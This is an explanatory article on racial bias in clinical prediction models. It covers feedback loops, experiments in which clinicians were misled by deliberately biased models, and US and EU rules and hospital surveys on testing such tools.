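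A stated role for race is not enough, however, if the label is wrong. Before keeping race, a developer should check the label, for example by testing a random sample of patients. The developer should also count the patients who cross the treatment threshold when the model includes race and when it doesn't, because the lung equations with and without race had nearly the same AUROC but classified millions of people differently.

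All of this requires hospitals and insurers to keep recording race, even for models that don't use it. In July 2025, Medicare stopped collecting race and ethnicity data it had used in its mortality ratings for dialysis centres, which compare a centre's deaths with the number expected for its patients. Brown University (2026) reports that thousands of centres could now appear better or worse without any change in their care, which may influence where patients go for dialysis.

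## What happens to patients, and who has to check the models?

A dialysis rating or a risk score affects patients only when somebody acts on it, so the same prediction can help or harm them. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes software that predicted which patients would miss their appointments and double-booked their slots. If both patients turned up, they got less time with the clinician. People often miss appointments because they lack transport or child care, so double-booking can give the least time to patients who already struggle to reach the clinic. Instead of double-booking, the health system chose to offer patients likely to miss appointments flexible times, remote visits and help with transport or child care.

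### How a wrong score reaches a patient

If a hospital uses a network to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, an ill patient whom the network classifies as healthy waits longer for a diagnosis. A patient whose spending score is too low never hears about the care programme, so neither the patient nor the doctor has a reason to complain. False alarms are easier to notice. About seven in eight alerts from the first Epic sepsis model at Michigan were for patients without sepsis. These alerts can lead to needless blood tests and antibiotics, and staff who see many of them may start to ignore correct alerts.

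Researchers have measured which patients these models miss far better than they have measured the harm that follows. Obermeyer and colleagues counted which patients qualified for extra care, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues counted ill patients whom networks classified as healthy from stored X-rays. Neither study followed patients to see who became sicker as a result. The kidney formula provides more direct evidence of harm, because Black transplant candidates lost credit for a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, but its race coefficient was a published number rather than a learned shortcut.

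Researchers could use a cutoff as one way to measure the harm from a learned shortcut. Patients just above and just below the 97th percentile of a spending score are nearly alike, but only those above it qualify automatically for extra care. If those just below it later have more emergencies, the difference is an estimate of the harm from not qualifying automatically. Researchers could compare that harm for Black and White patients.

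### A feedback loop over five years

The hypothetical hospital that tested only half of group B immediately stopped finding illness there, because nobody in B reached its clinic's cutoff. A feedback loop that develops more slowly is harder to notice. Suppose again that groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 200 of them ill, and that new patients with the same rate of illness replace them every year. The hospital can run 1,000 tests a year. In the first year, it tests 600 people in A and 400 in B, picked at random within each group, and records everyone else as healthy. At the end of each year, it trains a model on that year's records and moves 100 tests to the group with the higher predicted risk.

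| Year | Tests in A | Tests in B | Recorded cases in A | Recorded cases in B | Ill people missed in B | Model's AUROC on the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 120 | 80 | 120 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 140 | 60 | 140 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 160 | 40 | 160 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 900 | 100 | 180 | 20 | 180 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0.78 |

The hospital finds 200 cases and misses 200 every year, but by the fifth year all the missed cases are in group B. The yearly totals don't show this change. The model appears to improve each year, although its only input is the patient's group.

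The hospital could discover the problem by looking only at the people it tested. In every year in which B has any tests, 20% of them find illness, the same share as in A. If B were healthier, its tests would find illness less often. Doctors don't test at random, though. If they first test the people who look most ill, the few tests in B will find illness more often than the many in A, which is a clearer sign that B has too few tests.

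Successful treatment can also affect later models. If an alert leads to prompt care and the patient survives, a model trained on the outcomes may learn that such patients are at low risk, as the pneumonia models did with asthma patients.

### Do clinicians catch the error?

Optum defended its spending score partly on the grounds that doctors also know their patients, but doctors at the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied corrected very little of the disparity. Experiments can test more directly whether doctors correct a biased model, because the researchers know exactly how they biased it.

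For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two cases without help, then six with predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the X-rays meant to explain the predictions.

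Without help, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how the predictions changed it, in percentage points.

| Prediction | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 points of the loss from biased predictions, but the 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may not have helped. The biased predictions did almost four times as much harm as the standard ones did good. If the same effects held on a ward, a model without heat maps would do more harm than good if more than about one patient in five received a biased prediction. Real shortcuts may be less obvious, though, and clinicians who work with a model for months may learn its faults.

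Other studies also give little reason to rely on explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Wrong predictions either had no significant effect or led them to a wrong answer. When the model was wrong, participants who saw explanations lost somewhat more confidence, as they should, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm an effect.

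### Advice that tells and advice that flags

The wording of a model's advice may matter more than an explanation does. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to respond to eight fictitious calls to a crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether they described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether they mentioned that he was Muslim.

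One group of participants had no AI advice. The others saw advice from either an unbiased model or one that was much more likely to suggest police help for African-American and Muslim men. The advice either recommended calling for police help or flagged a risk of violence. The researchers made the biased model by retraining GPT-2, an early language model, on only 2,000 short example sentences.

The table gives odds ratios for the clinicians. In the first two columns, a ratio of 1 means the man's identity made no difference to the odds of calling the police. The last column shows how much the advice raised those odds.

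| Advice | African-American | Muslim | Model suggested police |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Recommendation, biased model | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Flag, unbiased model | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Flag, biased model | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Without advice, the clinicians showed no significant bias. With biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a Caucasian man. At that ratio, a clinician who would call the police 30% of the time for a Caucasian man would call about 40% of the time for an African-American man in the same situation. The ratio was similar for people without clinical training, at 1.55, so expertise gave little protection.

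Clinicians did not follow the biased model when it only raised a flag. The evidence that flags removed the racial disparity is weaker than the evidence that they changed behaviour, because the 95% intervals for 1.54 (1.06 to 2.25) and 1.12 (0.76 to 1.65) overlap widely. Flags also have a drawback, because clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags less than its recommendations. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored the biased flags because the model raised them unreasonably often. A model with a less obvious bias might still mislead them.

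Participants may also have been on their guard because the descriptions stated race and religion explicitly. The researchers acknowledge that a name, a voice or a picture might have revealed biases that the written cases did not.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) used video instead. Fifty doctors watched an actor playing a patient with chest pain, either a white man or a Black woman, proposed a plan and then consulted an AI system. This design can test whether AI help changes decisions differently for the two patients. But the study did not use a deliberately biased model, so it does not replicate either earlier experiment.

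Human review changes decisions when someone has to do it. WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on federal policy by Nonalgorithmic, reports that the software approved 62% of requests in Texas and that approvals rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Reviewers reversed 22 of every 38 decisions not to approve. The figures don't show whether they treated racial groups equally. An unapproved request also prompts someone to look again, whereas an X-ray that a network classifies as normal may not.

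### What anti-discrimination law requires of American hospitals

If clinicians can't reliably catch biased predictions, someone has to check the models themselves, and in the United States much of this duty falls on hospitals and insurers. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The final rule in the Federal Register (2024) includes a section on "patient care decision support tools". The law firm Manatt explains in *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* that these range from paper flowcharts and formulas to algorithms and software in medical devices.

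*Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, a regulation that CustomsMobile reprints as it stood in February 2026, sets a general ban on discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the use of these tools. Organisations also have an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

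The duty to identify tools fits the old kidney formula well, because race was an input, but it fits learned shortcuts less well. Although a chest X-ray network can detect race in the pixels, it receives only an image, so on a plain reading it has no input that measures race. Optum's model also excluded race. A hospital would still have had to identify it because its inputs included age and sex, but a review of only those two inputs would have missed the racial disparity. The general ban covers both models, but a hospital can comply only if it looks for disparities in the results.

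Hospitals had to comply by May 1, 2025. In *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, the American College of Radiology reported that changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made it less clear whether the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would enforce the rule.

### The end of the federal model card

Hospitals can check a model more easily if its vendor has to describe it. Since January 2025, vendors of federally certified record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, according to Nonalgorithmic. These "model cards" cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks, how the developer tested it, and how the developer plans to maintain it. Vendors also had to manage the tool's risks.

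Both requirements end on December 28, 2026, under a rule known as HTI-5. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the HHS office that runs the certification programme, presents the rule in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) as a way to reduce burdens on developers and give hospitals more choice. ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*) but removed 14. It kept the plan to abolish model cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also ends federal checks on whether vendors watch for model drift, a loss of accuracy as patients or practices change. The projected savings of $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year, are for the whole rule, so they don't show what the model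 cards cost.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the anti-discrimination rule. At the proposal stage, it also cited a lack of proven clinical benefit, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of record software, welcomed several of the changes in the final rule but did not mention model cards in its statement.

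A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not clinicians. This is a good answer to ONC's first argument, because a buyer needs to know a model's label and training data before anyone uses the model on a patient. Hospitals can still demand the 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but vendors will no longer have to provide them to everyone.

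Disclosure alone would not have prevented the best-known failure. UnitedHealth said that Optum's model was designed to predict cost, but health systems used it to find patients with the greatest medical needs. A model card can list what a model was trained to predict, but the buyer still has to check whether that suits the intended use.

### What the FDA reviews

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device, including networks that read X-rays. For most AI devices, the manufacturer has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Showing equivalence usually doesn't require a trial showing that patients do better, and it can't establish how the model will perform on a particular hospital's patients.

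Much software in medical records falls outside this review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports a health professional's decision if it doesn't analyse images or signals and if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The last condition is meant to ensure that the professional doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. A short formula meets this condition more easily than a neural network does. But the experiment with biased models shows that clinicians often follow a wrong prediction even when they have the patient's symptoms, test results and X-ray.

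According to Nonalgorithmic, the anti-discrimination rule will be the only remaining federal safeguard of this kind for tools that the FDA doesn't review. The rule deals with discrimination and does not require anyone to show that a model is accurate.

### The European Union's later deadlines

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the duty on developers. It classifies most AI medical devices as high-risk, and their developers must examine training data for biases that could endanger health or lead to unlawful discrimination, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. Hospitals that use a high-risk system must assign trained staff to oversee it and monitor how it operates. The Act also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, though the American experiments give reason to doubt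 that awareness alone will be enough.

None of these duties applies yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices, has until August 2, 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). According to a European Parliament summary, the delay is meant to ensure that technical standards and support measures are ready first. Products already on sale by the relevant date generally come under the new duties only if their design later changes significantly, so the duties may not cover some current models for years.

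Manufacturers wanted a bigger change. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, MedTech Europe and other industry groups asked for high-risk AI duties to apply only through the EU's existing medical device laws, so that companies would have a single set of rules. Parliament had proposed a version of this, but the final agreement kept both sets of rules. The device laws still apply to AI devices before 2028.

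The Omnibus also widened the legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as race, to detect bias.

### How many hospitals test for bias?

The best available figures come from a survey of American hospitals, partly funded by the federal government. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The table covers hospitals that used predictive models.

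| Hospitals that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Only some or a few models for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Only some or a few models for bias | 29% | 17% |

The table helps explain why accounts of the 2023 survey seem to disagree. The University of Minnesota, describing a study of the survey, says that only 44% of hospitals tested for bias, whereas the federal report gives 73%. The 44% matches the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models, while the 73% also includes those that tested only a few.

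In a survey, 74% of hospitals reported testing at least some of their models for bias in 2024, and another 21% didn't know whether they had. Only about half of the hospitals invited responded, and the survey didn't establish what the tests involved. A hospital could truthfully report testing for bias if it had compared a spending score with actual spending for Black and White patients, a test that Optum's model would have passed.

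Hospitals also overlook some models because they don't seem medical. In Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, the researchers behind the 2023 study suggest that hospitals may wrongly regard administrative uses, such as automated billing, as lower risk. Among hospitals that use predictive models, the share using them for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024. A mistake in billing software can later affect a clinical model trained on the bills.

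### Can a hospital audit a model it bought?

Testing takes staff and money that many hospitals lack. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive models, compared with 37% of independent ones. Small, rural and independent hospitals that did use models were also less likely to test them for accuracy and bias. Stricter testing duties could lead such hospitals to avoid useful software, or to buy everything from a large vendor that can handle the paperwork.

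Leaving the checks to hospitals is also a problem. Of the hospitals that use predictive models, 80% get at least some of them from the company that supplies their record software. They often can't retrain these models or see the training data, which rules out many methods for detecting shortcuts. Local testing is more common at hospitals that build their own models. The 2023 study attributes this to expertise, since building and testing models take similar skills.

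Small hospitals also have too few patients to detect racial gaps in a model's performance, however skilled their staff are. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with sepsis a year, 85 White and 15 Black, and its sepsis model misses 20% of cases in White patients and 30% in Black patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance, the hospital would need about 935 cases in White patients and 165 in Black patients. That would take eleven years, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

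A vendor with hundreds of hospitals as customers could collect that many cases in weeks, if the hospitals shared their results and recorded race. Optum repeated the analysis of its spending model on 3.7 million patients after the researchers contacted it. But a vendor has little commercial reason to look for faults in its product, and a count based on recorded diagnoses will miss patients whose sepsis nobody recognised. Some hospitals would still need to examine a sample of patients whom neither the model nor the doctors had identified as having sepsis.
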